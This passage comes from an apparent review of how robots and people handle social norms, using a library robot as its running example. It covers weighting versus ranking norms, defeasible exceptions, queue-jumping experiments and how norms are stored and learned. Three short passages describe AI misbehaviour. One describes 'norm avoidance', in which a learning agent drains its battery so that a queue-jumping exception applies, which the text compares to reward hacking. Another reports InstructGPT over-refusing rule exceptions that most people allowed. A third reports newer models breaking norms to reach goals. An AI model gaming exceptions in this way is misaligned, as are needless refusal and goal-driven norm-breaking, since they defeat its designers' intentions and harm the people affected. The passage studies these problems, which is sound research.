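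The method also slows down as the number of norms grows. With four norms, the robot has 16 possible combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step. With the 40 prohibitions the library robot might need, it would have more than a trillion. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest first picking out the norms likely to be relevant, so this kind of planner depends on norm activation working well.

A more basic difficulty is that minor violations add up. Suppose the library robot has promised twelve readers a book each by noon, and each promise is a norm of weight 1. It can be on time only by pushing past a reader on crutches, which breaks a norm of weight 10. Being late would break all twelve promises, for a total weight of 12, so the robot pushes past the reader.

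The designer could raise the grave norm's weight to 100, but the robot would then push past to keep 101 promises. Even at a weight of 40,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring somebody would count for only 4, so the vacuum robot would run that risk to avoid interrupting a telephone call, which counts for 5. Malle's ordering of norm words by strength does not justify adding strengths in this way.

### Ranking instead of adding

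A strict ranking prevents several minor norms from together outweighing a more serious one. The robot first compares its options on the most serious norm alone, and uses the next norm only to break ties. It will therefore not push past the reader on crutches to keep its promises, however many it has made.

But exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. Driving through the reading room carries a slightly higher risk of hurting someone than standing still, perhaps one in ten million. Under a strict ranking, that difference alone decides what the robot does, so it never moves, regardless of its promises, the queue or the book.

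*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on software agents that learn by trial and error, describes a compromise called thresholded lexicographic selection. The agent applies its criteria in order of priority. For each criterion, it keeps the actions that meet a set threshold, or only the best if none do, and then judges those by the next criterion. If the threshold were a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury, the library robot could treat all safer routes alike and choose the fastest.

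Someone has to choose the threshold, and Alcaraz calls the choice arbitrary. Risks below the threshold can also add up. If the robot runs a 1-in-2,000 risk of injuring somebody on each of a thousand separate errands, each errand is under the threshold, but the chance that it injures somebody on at least one of them is about 39%.

People sometimes behave as if they ranked norms strictly. In an experiment published in 2000 by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a boy's liver transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once, as though weighing the two were wrong. An additive planner weighs everything, so people might object to it even when they agree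 with its decisions.

Such refusals seem to have limits. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found, also in 2000, that people who said they would never trade a value away often did so when the harm was small or unlikely enough. This is closer to a ranking with thresholds than to a strict ranking.

People usually think it wrong to damage someone else's property for money, but few treat this norm as absolute. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses cases from earlier psychological studies in which a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property without permission. The stranger either offers Hank between $100 and $1 million or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. In 43 of the 54 combinations of damage and offer, most people said that Hank should refuse. Only 3% accepted breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% accepted painting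 over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save the son's life.

### Norms with exceptions built in

Weighing and ranking both assume that every norm in the conflict still applies. A defeasible norm works differently: it holds by default and gives way when an exception applies. Alcaraz defines a defeated norm as follows. Suppose there is an obligation O(p) and a permission P(not p | q), which allows people not to do p when q is the case. The obligation is defeated when the agent can infer q from what it knows. One can then rewrite the norm as:

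(not q) → O(p)

Let p be keeping quiet and q be a fire. The robot must keep quiet unless it can infer that there is a fire. Here "not q" means only that the robot cannot infer q, which is weaker than knowing that q is false, so the robot does not have to rule out a fire, a flood and a heart attack before it whispers. But a robot whose sensors are too poor to detect a fire will keep whispering during one.

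Alcaraz separates non-compliance from violation. A robot that shouts during a fire does not comply with the norm of quiet, but it does not violate it either, because the fire has defeated the norm. On the view closer to Ross, the same shout is a justified violation, and silence would still have been ideal. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner fits Ross's view, since the robot incurs a penalty for every norm it suspends, however good the reason.

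Exceptions can have exceptions. Suppose the fire alarm rings, but the librarian has announced a test. Alcaraz represents such cases as arguments that attack one another. "The alarm is ringing" attacks "keep quiet", and "this is a test" attacks "the alarm is ringing". Nothing attacks "this is a test", so the robot accepts it and rejects "the alarm is ringing". The norm of quiet then has no successful attacker left, so it applies again. If smoke appeared, "there is smoke" would attack "this is a test", and the robot would shout.

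An agent that learns from rewards can exploit exceptions. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. If the library let the robot jump the queue whenever its battery was nearly flat, the robot might learn to run its battery down before arriving, and so avoid ever queuing without violating the norm. Whoever writes an exception for a machine therefore has to consider whether the machine can create the conditions that trigger it.

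People do not always separate exceptions from excuses. Someone who breaks a rule by accident has an excuse, because the rule still applied but the person is not to blame. Yet when people consider specific examples of blameless, unintentional breaches, about half say that nobody broke a rule. Turri's *Excuse Validation* examines this effect across cultures. A robot that learned exceptions by asking people whether someone had broken a rule would learn some false ones. For example, it might conclude that the ban on drinks does not cover people who forgot they were holding a cup.

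### When people accept queue-jumping

Queuing is a useful test of how people decide on exceptions because everyone knows the rule and can think of cases where it seems not to apply. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people recruited online to imagine a queue at a delicatessen, a bathroom or an airport security check. They read short descriptions of people who wanted to go to the front and said whether doing so was acceptable in each case. There were 25 descriptions across the three places. In one, a customer had dropped his spoon, and in another, a customer wanted to buy a second soda.

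Participants also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off jumping the queue would make the person who did it, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone in the queue combined. They were also asked what would happen if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. Philosophers call this way of judging an action universalisation.

In a version of the data that Jin and colleagues used, 88% of 86 people would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first, while only 5% would let someone jump the queue to catch a flight that left in three hours. A flat rule against queue-jumping cannot explain the difference. Awad and colleagues also tried a slightly subtler rule, that people may go to the front if they don't want the main service, such as buying food at the delicatessen. This rule fits the cases of the spoon and the soda, but not the diabetic, who does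 want to buy something.

The rating about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with whether people accepted the queue-jumping. The benefit to the queue-jumper seemed to make no difference, which is odd given how readily people made way for the diabetic. Perhaps people consider urgent need but not mere advantage, and a single "better off" scale mixes the two.

Awad and colleagues used these results to build a model that estimates the effects of each case and then predicts the verdict. In a later summary under the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) reported that it predicted individual answers with 78.7% accuracy. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method with no assumptions about moral psychology built in, had the same accuracy. The model is faster and easier to interpret than XGBoost, but its accuracy is not evidence that people reason in the model's steps.

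### Purpose, consequences or what everyone would accept

At least three explanations fit these results. People may ask whether queue-jumping defeats the purpose of the queue, whether it does more harm than good, or whether everyone could agree to allow it. Ordinary examples rarely distinguish between these explanations. For instance, letting the diabetic go first does little harm, respects the point of queuing, and is something most people would agree to.

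*Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022) used a video game to separate the effects of a line's purpose from those of delay. Eight characters stood in line to collect water. On some maps there was a single well or access point, so the line ensured that everyone got a fair turn. On others the line served no purpose, for instance because all eight could reach a stream at once. In each video, one, several or all of the characters left the line and went straight to the water. The researchers analysed the answers of 58 people, who judged a single character in each of 21 videos.

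| Who left the line | Acceptable when no line was needed | Acceptable when a line was needed |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 89.1% | 28.0% |
| Three or four | 96.6% | 57.3% |
| All eight | 95.4% | 72.0% |

No participant thought it was always wrong to leave the line. Whether a line was needed still strongly affected people's judgments after the researchers controlled for the total delay. In a second study, the characters had to commit to their choices before the game began, so nobody could lead others to leave by setting a bad example. People still judged leaving more harshly when a line was needed.

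This is good evidence that people consider the purpose of the rule and not just its wording. It is less clear that they were making exceptions, because participants may have felt that eight people standing in single file beside a long stream were not really in a queue. Total delay is also a crude measure of harm, because it stays the same if one person gains a minute and another loses one.

In the right-hand column, leaving a necessary line became more acceptable as more characters did it, which suggests that a norm binds people less when others have stopped following it. That would fit Bicchieri's view that people prefer to comply only if enough others do. But even when all eight had left and there was no line to stand in, over a quarter of the judgements were still that leaving was wrong.

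In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) used 39 maps to compare universalisation with several measures of consequences. They simulated what would happen if every character felt free to leave, with each one repeatedly taking the shortest open path to the water. For the case where only one character left, they measured the change in everyone's total time, how much time and how many places others lost, and the gap between the first and last to finish.

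On one map, a character slips into a narrow path that leads to the only well. This improves the total time, makes the finishing times more equal, and delays the others very little, but participants still judged it wrong. In the simulation where everyone did the same, everyone fared badly. Across the maps, the researchers found that universalisation played an important part in people's judgements, alongside consequences.

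In an earlier paper, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told participants what would happen if everyone acted alike. In a story about a fishing village, for example, participants learned how many people could use a new hook before the fish ran out. In the water game, participants had to imagine the outcome themselves, which is much harder because each character's best route depends on what the other seven do. *How do People Universalize?* compares models of how people might do this, from quick rules of thumb to more exhaustive search.

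An old weakness of universalisation is that the answer depends on how one describes the action. A delicatessen queue would collapse if everyone who was hungry went to the front, but hardly anyone would notice if everyone in urgent need of sugar did. Awad and colleagues asked about "everyone who was in this situation" and left participants to decide what the situation was. Some participants may have first decided that the diabetic deserved to go ahead, then described the case narrowly enough to support that judgement.

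In a summer-camp story from Jin and colleagues' collection, participants' judgments about breaking a rule depended on both its purpose and the consequences. The camp has banned "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool curled up in a ball, and the participants know why. When the rule was meant to protect children's art from splashes, only 32% would let a girl jump if she made a big splash but no noise. When it was meant to protect the art class from noise, 70% would let a girl jump to escape a bee, although she would probably disturb the class. A good enough reason can apparently excuse an act that defeats the rule's purpose. A robot would therefore have to take into account both the rule's purpose and what is at stake.

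### How language models handled exceptions

In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested language models on 148 such cases about queues, property and the pool. In 58 of them, most people had accepted breaking the rule. The researchers scored the models by accuracy and by F1, a measure with a maximum of 100 on which models score low if they always give the same answer.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
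| Always forbid | 46.0 | 60.8% |
| Guess at random | 49.4 | 48.8% |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2% |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 64.5 | 66.1% |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, and Delphi++ was trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements and another 200,000 situations. When asked directly, InstructGPT was far too strict. In 98.5% of its errors, it prohibited something that most people allowed, and 79% of its explanations repeated the rule without accounting for what was unusual about the case. For example, it prohibited cannonballing to protect an art class even on a day with no art class.

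The guiding questions took the model through the steps that people seem to follow, from the purpose of the rule, to who would gain or lose, and finally to whether breaking the rule was acceptable. This raised F1 by more than ten points and made the errors less one-sided. But accuracy rose by less than two points, and was only about five points better than forbidding everything. The model was also worst at the question about purpose, where its F1 of 36.6 was below the 41.5 for random guessing. The improvement probably came more from considering gains and losses than from understanding what the rules were for.

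These models are several generations old, so little can be inferred about current ones from their scores. Newer systems had nearly the opposite fault in the *NormAct* experiments, where they often broke a norm to reach their goal. The two tests measure different things, since models give a verdict in the first and a plan in the second. A fair test of the library robot would combine them, with ordinary days when it should queue and a few cases where most people would want it to go to the front.

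### Approximating an agreement

If people judge exceptions partly by what everyone could accept, a machine might do the same. Contractualism is the philosophical view that moral rules are the ones the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Negotiating every decision is impossible, so Levine and other psychologists proposed in 2023 that people approximate the agreement with methods that take less effort. They call this resource-rational contractualism, where "resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and thought.

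In 2025 Levine and a larger group extended the idea to machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They propose that an AI system should have a range of methods, from quick to costly, and choose between them according to how much is at stake and how unusual the case is. At the library desk, this could work as follows:

- On an ordinary afternoon, the robot follows the rule and queues.
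- If a reader with the wrong book asks to go ahead of it, the robot considers what would happen if everyone with a wrong book did so.
- If the library is deciding whether robots should have a queue of their own, it works out what readers, staff and the robots' owners would each accept, or has someone ask them.

The proposal explains why rules, consequences and universalisation all appear in the experiments, since each is a rough guide to what people would agree to. It also gives a reason for following simple rules most of the time. But this breadth makes the proposal hard to refute. Unless it predicts in advance which method people will use in each case, one can attribute any decision to one of the methods.

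The exceptions a machine allows depend largely on who takes part in the imagined agreement and on what terms. They will change if the designer leaves out the cleaners or gives the robot's owner a larger say. The robot must also detect that a case is unusual before it will spend effort on it, and it may fail to do so for the same reasons it fails to detect a norm. A robot in a hurry also has a stake in the result, so it would be safer to let it decide by itself when others may go ahead of it, but have it ask before it goes ahead of them.

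### Whether anyone could list the exceptions

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy would doubt that any set of principles can settle such cases. He defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But Dancy says that if the lender turns out to have stolen the book from the library, the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the lender.

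Ross would say the duty to return the book still exists but a stronger duty outweighs it, whereas Dancy says there is no such duty in this case. If Dancy is right, adding an exception for stolen books does not complete the rule, because that exception can have exceptions of its own. For example, the lender may have stolen the book back from someone who had stolen it from her. No finite list of exceptions would be enough, and a robot that relied on one would eventually meet a case its designers had not foreseen.

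The experiments support Dancy to the extent that people make exceptions nobody has taught them. Probably nobody in Kwon's studies had learned a rule about leaving a line of cartoon characters beside a stream. But the results count against the idea that each case is independent of the others. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways. If any combination could change the verdict unpredictably, strangers would have little reason to agree about new cases, yet 88% of them agreed about the diabetic.

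Particularists can also accept defaults. Dancy allows that some facts count as reasons unless something about the case prevents it, so people need an explanation when a promise doesn't matter but not when it does. This is close to how a defeasible norm works, except that nobody has to write down all the exceptions beforehand. The library robot could queue by default, keep a short list of common exceptions, and store the purpose of the queue for other cases. If a man ran in and said his child was locked in the basement, the list would not cover his case, but the robot could work out that nobody in the queue would want him to wait.

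## List, network, grammar or habit: how norms hang together

The library robot has a default rule for queuing, a few exceptions, and a note of what the queue is for. It could store every other norm the same way, in separate, unconnected records. Nobody knows whether people do something similar. Researchers have suggested that people hold norms as a list of rules, as a network, as the output of a few general principles, or as habits without stored rules. The difference matters most in new situations, such as when no rule mentions an act or a norm has just changed.

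### Separate rules in a list

A list is the simplest arrangement. Sripada and Stich's model includes a database of rules, which people could search for entries that match their situation. A visitor entering the library would find one entry about noise, another about food and another about coats. The entries are independent, so if the library starts to allow food, the visitor changes only the food entry.

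A list works well for arbitrary rules. Nobody could infer from a general principle that a particular library requires coats to be left at the door, so visitors have to remember the rule. But a list doesn't cover acts it doesn't mention, except through a default such as natural liberty, which permits whatever isn't forbidden. Most of the people who would let a diabetic go to the front of a queue had probably never learned a rule about diabetics, so they must have had something more than a list, or some way of reasoning from its entries.

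### Links between norms

Malle and colleagues suggest that norms form a network. Each node is an instruction to act, with a number for how strongly people demand it. A link between two nodes represents the probability that both norms come to mind in the same context. In a library, "be quiet" might have a strong link to "silence your phone" and none to "wear a helmet". They expect the network to have a core of important or widely shared norms and a periphery of weaker ones. A visitor would think of the core norms first, and then of the norms linked to them.

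They also expect the network to be a "small world", in which norms form tight clusters but a short chain of links joins almost any two of them. Suppose a robot has 5,000 norms arranged in a circle, each linked only to the five nearest on either side. The average chain between two norms would be about 250 links long. If one link in twenty ran to a randomly chosen norm instead, the average would drop below ten, and most of the clustering would remain. Real norms would cluster around places such as libraries and restaurants, and a norm like "wait your turn" could connect these clusters because it applies in both places.

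Networks of word meanings also have this structure, but Malle and colleagues expect norms to cluster even more tightly because so many are each tied to one kind of place. A norm network would also have to differ in content from a network of word meanings. The researchers point out that people associate tables with chairs, but are supposed to eat at the table and sit on the chair.

There is little evidence for such a network so far. In Malle and colleagues' early research, 94% of people named a scene's most common norm and 21% named the eighth most common. In the later experiment with photographs, people tended to list widely shared norms first, but this tendency accounted for only about 7% of the variation in order. Both results fit a network with a core and a periphery, but they would also fit a list of unlinked norms sorted by strength. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, apart from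 the tendency to list widely shared norms first, they had no direct evidence of how people organise norms.

They also left open whether one norm activates another or the same scene activates both. A picture of a reader with a phone beside her could bring "be quiet" and "silence your phone" to mind without either norm activating the other.

In *Beyond the single norm*, Sparkman and Weber (2023) tested whether a change in one norm spreads to others. They asked 1,000 people in the north-eastern United States how many others in the region held each of 50 views, mostly about offshore wind farms, energy and nature. Of the 1,225 pairs of answers, 845 were reliably correlated. The median correlation was 0.37 for pairs on the same topic and 0.18 for other pairs.

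In a later experiment with 2,474 people, Sparkman and Weber told some participants how common one of the views really was, for instance that 85% thought offshore wind a good source of energy. These participants then gave higher estimates for related views as well. On a seven-point scale, the predicted estimate was 4.24 for a view that correlated at 0.60 with the one mentioned, and 4.04 for an uncorrelated view. Estimates also seemed to rise for views connected only through a third view, but that effect was tiny and barely statistically significant.

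This is good evidence that people's beliefs about different norms affect one another, but the network differs from the one Malle and colleagues described. Most of the 50 views are opinions that nobody demands others hold, such as that wind farms create local jobs. The links show which estimates rise and fall together, not which norms come to mind together. Participants could also have inferred one view from another, since people who like wind farms probably think they create jobs.

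Sparkman and Weber cite a littering experiment that is closer to everyday norms. Cialdini and colleagues found that people littered least after reading a message against littering, more after one about recycling, and more still after one about voting. We would expect this if attention to one norm spreads to related norms. If the norms were separate entries in a list, a message about recycling should have worked no better than one about voting.

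### A grammar of acts and intentions

John Mikhail, the legal scholar who described natural liberty and residual prohibition, compares moral knowledge to knowledge of a language. People understand sentences they have never heard because they know a grammar, even if they cannot state its rules. Mikhail argues that people judge new cases similarly, by applying a few unconscious principles to what someone did, what they intended and what effects it had. On this account, people store the principles and a method for analysing acts, and use them to work out a verdict on each case instead of looking up a norm for it.

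His best-known examples are trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In outline, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Put the events in order. The bystander throws the switch, the trolley turns, the five survive and the one dies.
2. Mark the effects as good or bad. Saving the five is good, and the death is bad.
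3. Identify the purposes. The bystander's goal is to save the five, and turning the trolley is the means. The death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.
4. Apply the principles. One forbids striking or killing people on purpose. Another, the principle of double effect, allows an act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better option.

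The principles therefore allow the bystander to turn the trolley. Now suppose the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The numbers of people killed and saved are the same, but striking the man is now part of the means of stopping the trolley, so the first principle forbids it and double effect does not justify it. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, but many cannot explain why, as one would expect if the principles are unconscious.

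However, people's verdicts only loosely follow the distinction between means and side effects. In one variant, the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one man's body did not stop it. About half of people still accept turning the trolley. People are also more willing to drop the man through a trapdoor than to push him by hand, although both plans use him in the same way.

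Another objection is that in Mikhail's analysis, people judge what someone intended before they reach a moral verdict, but the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people's moral views affect what they count as intentional. When a company chairman doesn't care about a project's side effects, people tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if the project harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the project helps it.

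Mikhail also thinks that much of this grammar is inborn. Shaun Nichols and colleagues disagree, and Heyes (2024) credits them in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* with showing that general-purpose learning could produce several of the same patterns of judgement. This objection is about where the principles come from, so it leaves open the possibility that people learn a moral grammar and use it as Mikhail describes.

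The bigger limitation for the library robot is that principles about harm and intention do not include rules about coats or where the queue begins. A robot with a moral grammar would still need to store these local rules.

### Completing a pattern

People may follow most norms without storing rules for them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that the brain contains something like a large language model, which has learned a culture's patterns and predicts how they continue. In effect, people ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. The reading room, the visitor's role and whatever has just happened form the start of a pattern, and whispering is a likely continuation.

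On this account, people store connections shaped by past experience, with no separate entry about whispering. The theory predicts that people's behaviour depends on how closely a new situation resembles familiar ones. They might lower their voices in a bookshop that looks like a library, even if customers are allowed to chat there. The theory also explains why people can follow norms they cannot state, such as how far to stand from strangers.

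Leibo and colleagues also include rules in their account. They distinguish implicit norms, which people have absorbed into long-term memory through experience, from explicit norms, which people can state and reason about. For example, a visitor who reads a new sign banning laptops can follow this explicit norm at once, without having seen anyone else do so.

Leibo and colleagues hold that sanctions, which they take to include everything from prison to a frown, maintain norms. In their view, people know from their culture how others usually respond to a given behaviour. This view does not easily explain how a reading room can have a norm of quiet that nobody has ever had to enforce. They could reply that the readers have seen people frown at noise elsewhere.

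Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than theories in which people maximise rewards, because nobody has to specify in advance what people want. It is less clearly simpler than a list or a grammar, because it starts from a large language model that has billions of adjustable numbers and has already learned a culture. Because the theory starts after that learning, they accept that they have less to say about how children learn a culture. A model of that size could also behave as if it contained a list or a grammar, which makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone.

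### The case against an inborn norm system

Heyes also gives habit a large role, but she mainly disputes the claim that people are born with mechanisms specialised for norms. She argues that Sripada and Stich's evidence doesn't support it. Every society has norms, but societies with similar problems could have developed them independently. Norms are important, but so is reading, which was invented too recently to have its own inborn mechanism. Children respond to norms early, but they also get a lot of help early, including from adults' casual remarks.

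Heyes adds evidence against a dedicated mental store for what others require. Such a store should exclude information about what is merely common, but children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and explained this in terms such as "that's not allowed". In brain studies, learning that other people disagree with one's taste in faces or music engaged areas that process punishment. People also accept a loss to punish strangers' offences much less often in daily life than in economic games, where an experimenter is watching, which weakens the evidence that Sripada and Stich took from those games.

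In Heyes's account, young children learn to follow norms through ordinary rewards and by copying others. A Victorian child who earned smiles by standing up whenever an adult came in would eventually have done it without thinking and found it hard to stop. Children learn explicit rules later, when what people say teaches them to think about what is required and forbidden, so adults have both habits and rules.

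These arguments are stronger against an inborn system than against a list, because people could also learn a list. If the same brain areas respond to disagreement and to electric shocks, that suggests people learn from both in the same way, but it does not show how they store what they have learned.

### Everyday norms in ninety societies

If norms were unrelated entries in a list, there would be no particular reason to expect a few general concerns to predict them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. It covered 15 behaviours, such as laughing, eating, arguing and flirting, in ten situations, including a library, a funeral, a bus and a party. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

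Some participants also gave the main reason someone would disapprove of a behaviour. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, or that nobody would disapprove. They typically judged kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless.

Behaviours that more people called vulgar or inconsiderate were rated less appropriate on average (r = −0.85). Concerns about inconsiderateness and lack of sense in a given situation predicted even better how far a behaviour's rating there departed from its own average (r = −0.95). Whether people found something vulgar depended almost entirely on the behaviour, while the other two concerns depended heavily on the situation.

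However, the correlations partly result from how the question was asked. Anyone who answered that nobody would disapprove chose none of the three concerns, so a widely accepted behaviour was bound to score low on all of them. A better test would ask one group how much each behaviour would disturb other people, and a separate group whether it was appropriate.

The agreement between societies is harder to explain away. The researchers divided societies by whether they gave more weight to protecting individuals or to holding the group together. Both halves named nearly the same concerns for the same behaviours, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. Ratings also varied far more between situations than between societies. The samples were not representative, and more than half of the participants were students, so the real differences between societies may be larger.

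These results favour accounts in which people work out norms from a few shared considerations. This is the general idea of a grammar, but the considerations are not Mikhail's. His distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect hardly matters when the concern is that laughter disturbs readers. The list account fits worst because it doesn't explain the pattern. Its defenders could reply that these concerns shaped each community's norms over generations and that people now memorise the results. Eriksson and colleagues averaged many people's answers, so their data cannot rule this out.

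Some evidence also supports habit. People rated a behaviour as more appropriate in a situation when they thought it was more common there (r = 0.84), as both Heyes and Leibo and colleagues would expect. But the behaviour could instead be common because people tend to do what is appropriate.

Leibo and colleagues also say that the content of norms is largely arbitrary and that societies often have opposite norms. The survey found much more agreement than this suggests, perhaps because it covered behaviours such as shouting, which disturbs people almost anywhere. A survey about where to leave one's coat or whether to take off one's shoes might have found much less agreement.

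The survey did not test the network account, because nobody measured which norms came to mind together.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

The norms of ordinary libraries are a poor way to compare these accounts. "Be quiet" and "silence your phone" apply in the same room, serve the same purpose and concern similar acts, so any of the accounts could explain a connection between them. Researchers could instead invent a place and teach people its norms.

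Suppose volunteers make several virtual visits to an archive and learn four rules:

- Do not open the blue boxes, because light fades the papers inside.
- Do not raise the blinds in the hall, because light fades the papers there too.
- Do not open the blue drawers in the office, because the cabinet may tip over.
- Walk clockwise around the table that stands beside the boxes, because that is the custom.

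An archivist then announces that a new coating protects all the papers from light, so visitors may open the boxes. The announcement does not mention the other three rules. The volunteers judge whether it is now acceptable to break each of them.

| Account | Raising the blinds (same purpose) | Opening the drawers (similar act) | Walking anticlockwise (same room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | No change | No change | No change |
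| Network | Little change | Little change | More acceptable |
| Grammar | More acceptable | No change | No change |
| Pattern completion | Little change | More acceptable | Little change |

The network prediction assumes that a change spreads along links, as it did in the wind farm study. The pattern completion prediction is the least certain, because a powerful enough model would also learn that light is the problem. Researchers could make it more definite by training a language model on descriptions of the same visits and checking whether its mistakes match the volunteers'.

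Volunteers who store norms only as a list might also work out, given time, that the blinds no longer matter, so half the volunteers should have to answer almost immediately. If even those volunteers accepted raising the blinds, the result would support a fast, unconscious grammar. If only the volunteers with more time accepted it, the result would fit Heyes's combination of habits and learned reasoning, or a list that people can reason from when they have time.

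## How norms are learned from little evidence

People usually learn norms from very little evidence. Most adults new to a library would know how to behave there after seeing one sign, overhearing one reprimand and watching a few dozen strangers read. A robot would have to learn from much the same evidence, because nobody can list every local rule for it in advance.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues (2019) sort the evidence for norms into four kinds: instruction, other people's behaviour, the benefits and drawbacks of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

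Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm. A sign can state a norm and show its strength, since "forbidden" is stronger than "discouraged". A remark such as "everybody here makes a donation" also shows how common the behaviour is. But few norms appear on signs, and people may state them aloud even less often. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on family conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly, and usually just said "no!" or "don't!" when they did. Instructions also leave a lot out. A robot told to "be quiet near readers" still has to recognise a reader and decide how quiet to be.

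Watching people shows which prescriptions they follow, such as whether diners in a cafeteria clear their own dishes. But obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action, so the robot could watch the reading room all day without learning that people must not open each other's bags. Common behaviour can also reflect only a preference, like taking milk in coffee. Malle and colleagues suggest looking for uniformity, because people queue for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. Uniformity is weak evidence of a norm, though, because people also climb stairs in much the same way without a norm requiring it.

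If the robot instead asked what is normal, the answer would mix what people usually do with what they consider ideal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe divided 92 people into three groups and asked one group for the average amount of 20 things, another for the ideal amount and the third for the normal amount. People put average television watching at about four hours a day and the normal amount at about three. For 14 of the 20 topics, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. A robot that asked whether it is normal to whisper would therefore not learn how many people whisper or how strongly they demand it.

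Knowing who gains and who loses from a behaviour helps to separate norms from preferences. Everyone at the desk would rather be served at once, so people who wait are giving something up, which suggests a norm. A norm is also likely when behaviour benefits others, as holding a door does. If an act is rare and visibly hurts someone, there is probably a norm against it. But to use this evidence, the robot must know what people want. A student who works through a dull textbook all afternoon is also giving something up, but may do so because they want to pass an exam.

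Disapproval is the clearest sign that someone has broken a norm, and its intensity suggests how strong the norm is. But a robot can observe disapproval only after someone breaks a norm, which happens least in well-behaved communities, where we would most like it to learn. Approval is even rarer, because people tend to save praise for those who do more than a norm requires. Nobody praises a library patron for standing in line, so a robot that learned prescriptions from praise would learn to help with fallen shelves before it learned to queue.

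### The size principle

Even a clear reprimand leaves the rule uncertain. Suppose a librarian scolds a reader for putting a book on the floor. The rule might forbid an act, putting books on the floor, or an outcome, letting books lie there. A reader who walks past a book that someone else dropped would break only the second rule.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people can draw such distinctions by sound statistical reasoning, without an inborn moral grammar. Their account relies on the size principle: when several rules fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases is the most probable, other things being equal. May (2023) explains the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. If a friend rolls a hidden die twelve times and every roll is below 6, the die could have ten sides, but the odds favor six by (10/6)¹²,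 or about 459 to 1.

The same calculation works for the books. Suppose there are four ways to put a book on the floor and eight ways to let one stay there. The narrow rule covers 4 kinds of violation and the broad rule covers all 12. If every kind is equally likely to turn up as an example, then:

- Under the narrow rule, each example had a probability of 1/4.
- Under the broad rule, each example had a probability of 1/12.
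- Each example of putting a book on the floor therefore favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1.
- Three such examples favour it by 3³, or 27 to 1.

A learner who began with no preference between the rules would now be about 96% sure of the narrow one. A learner who started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely would still favour the narrow one, but only by 2.7 to 1. The learner can infer that leaving a book on the floor is allowed without being told, because if it were forbidden, someone would probably have been scolded for it by now.

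That inference depends on how the examples arise. Librarians easily notice a reader who drops a book, but not one who fails to pick it up. If each kind of omission were a tenth as likely to attract a reprimand as dropping a book, the three examples would favour the narrow rule by just 1.7 to 1. A robot that assumed librarians notice everything would be much too confident that it could ignore books on the floor.

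### What people infer from violations

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* also reports experiments, which the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes. When participants saw examples of people breaking a rule by doing something that caused an outcome, they applied the rule to other acts with similar effects, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. They applied it to such failures only when the examples included them.

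In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people inferred a rule about acts from a single example. In the case of the books, one example gives odds of only 3 to 1, so people may also expect rules to concern acts before they see any evidence. Ayars and Nichols call this expectation an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like, and suggest that people learn it because most of the rules they meet concern acts.

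Three studies tested the idea. In the first, participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned the rules about allowing were more likely to read a new rule the same way. In the second, three such rules changed people's expectations more than one did. In the third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

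These results show that experience can change the expectation within a single session, but not that experience created it, since people could be born with a bias and adjust it later.

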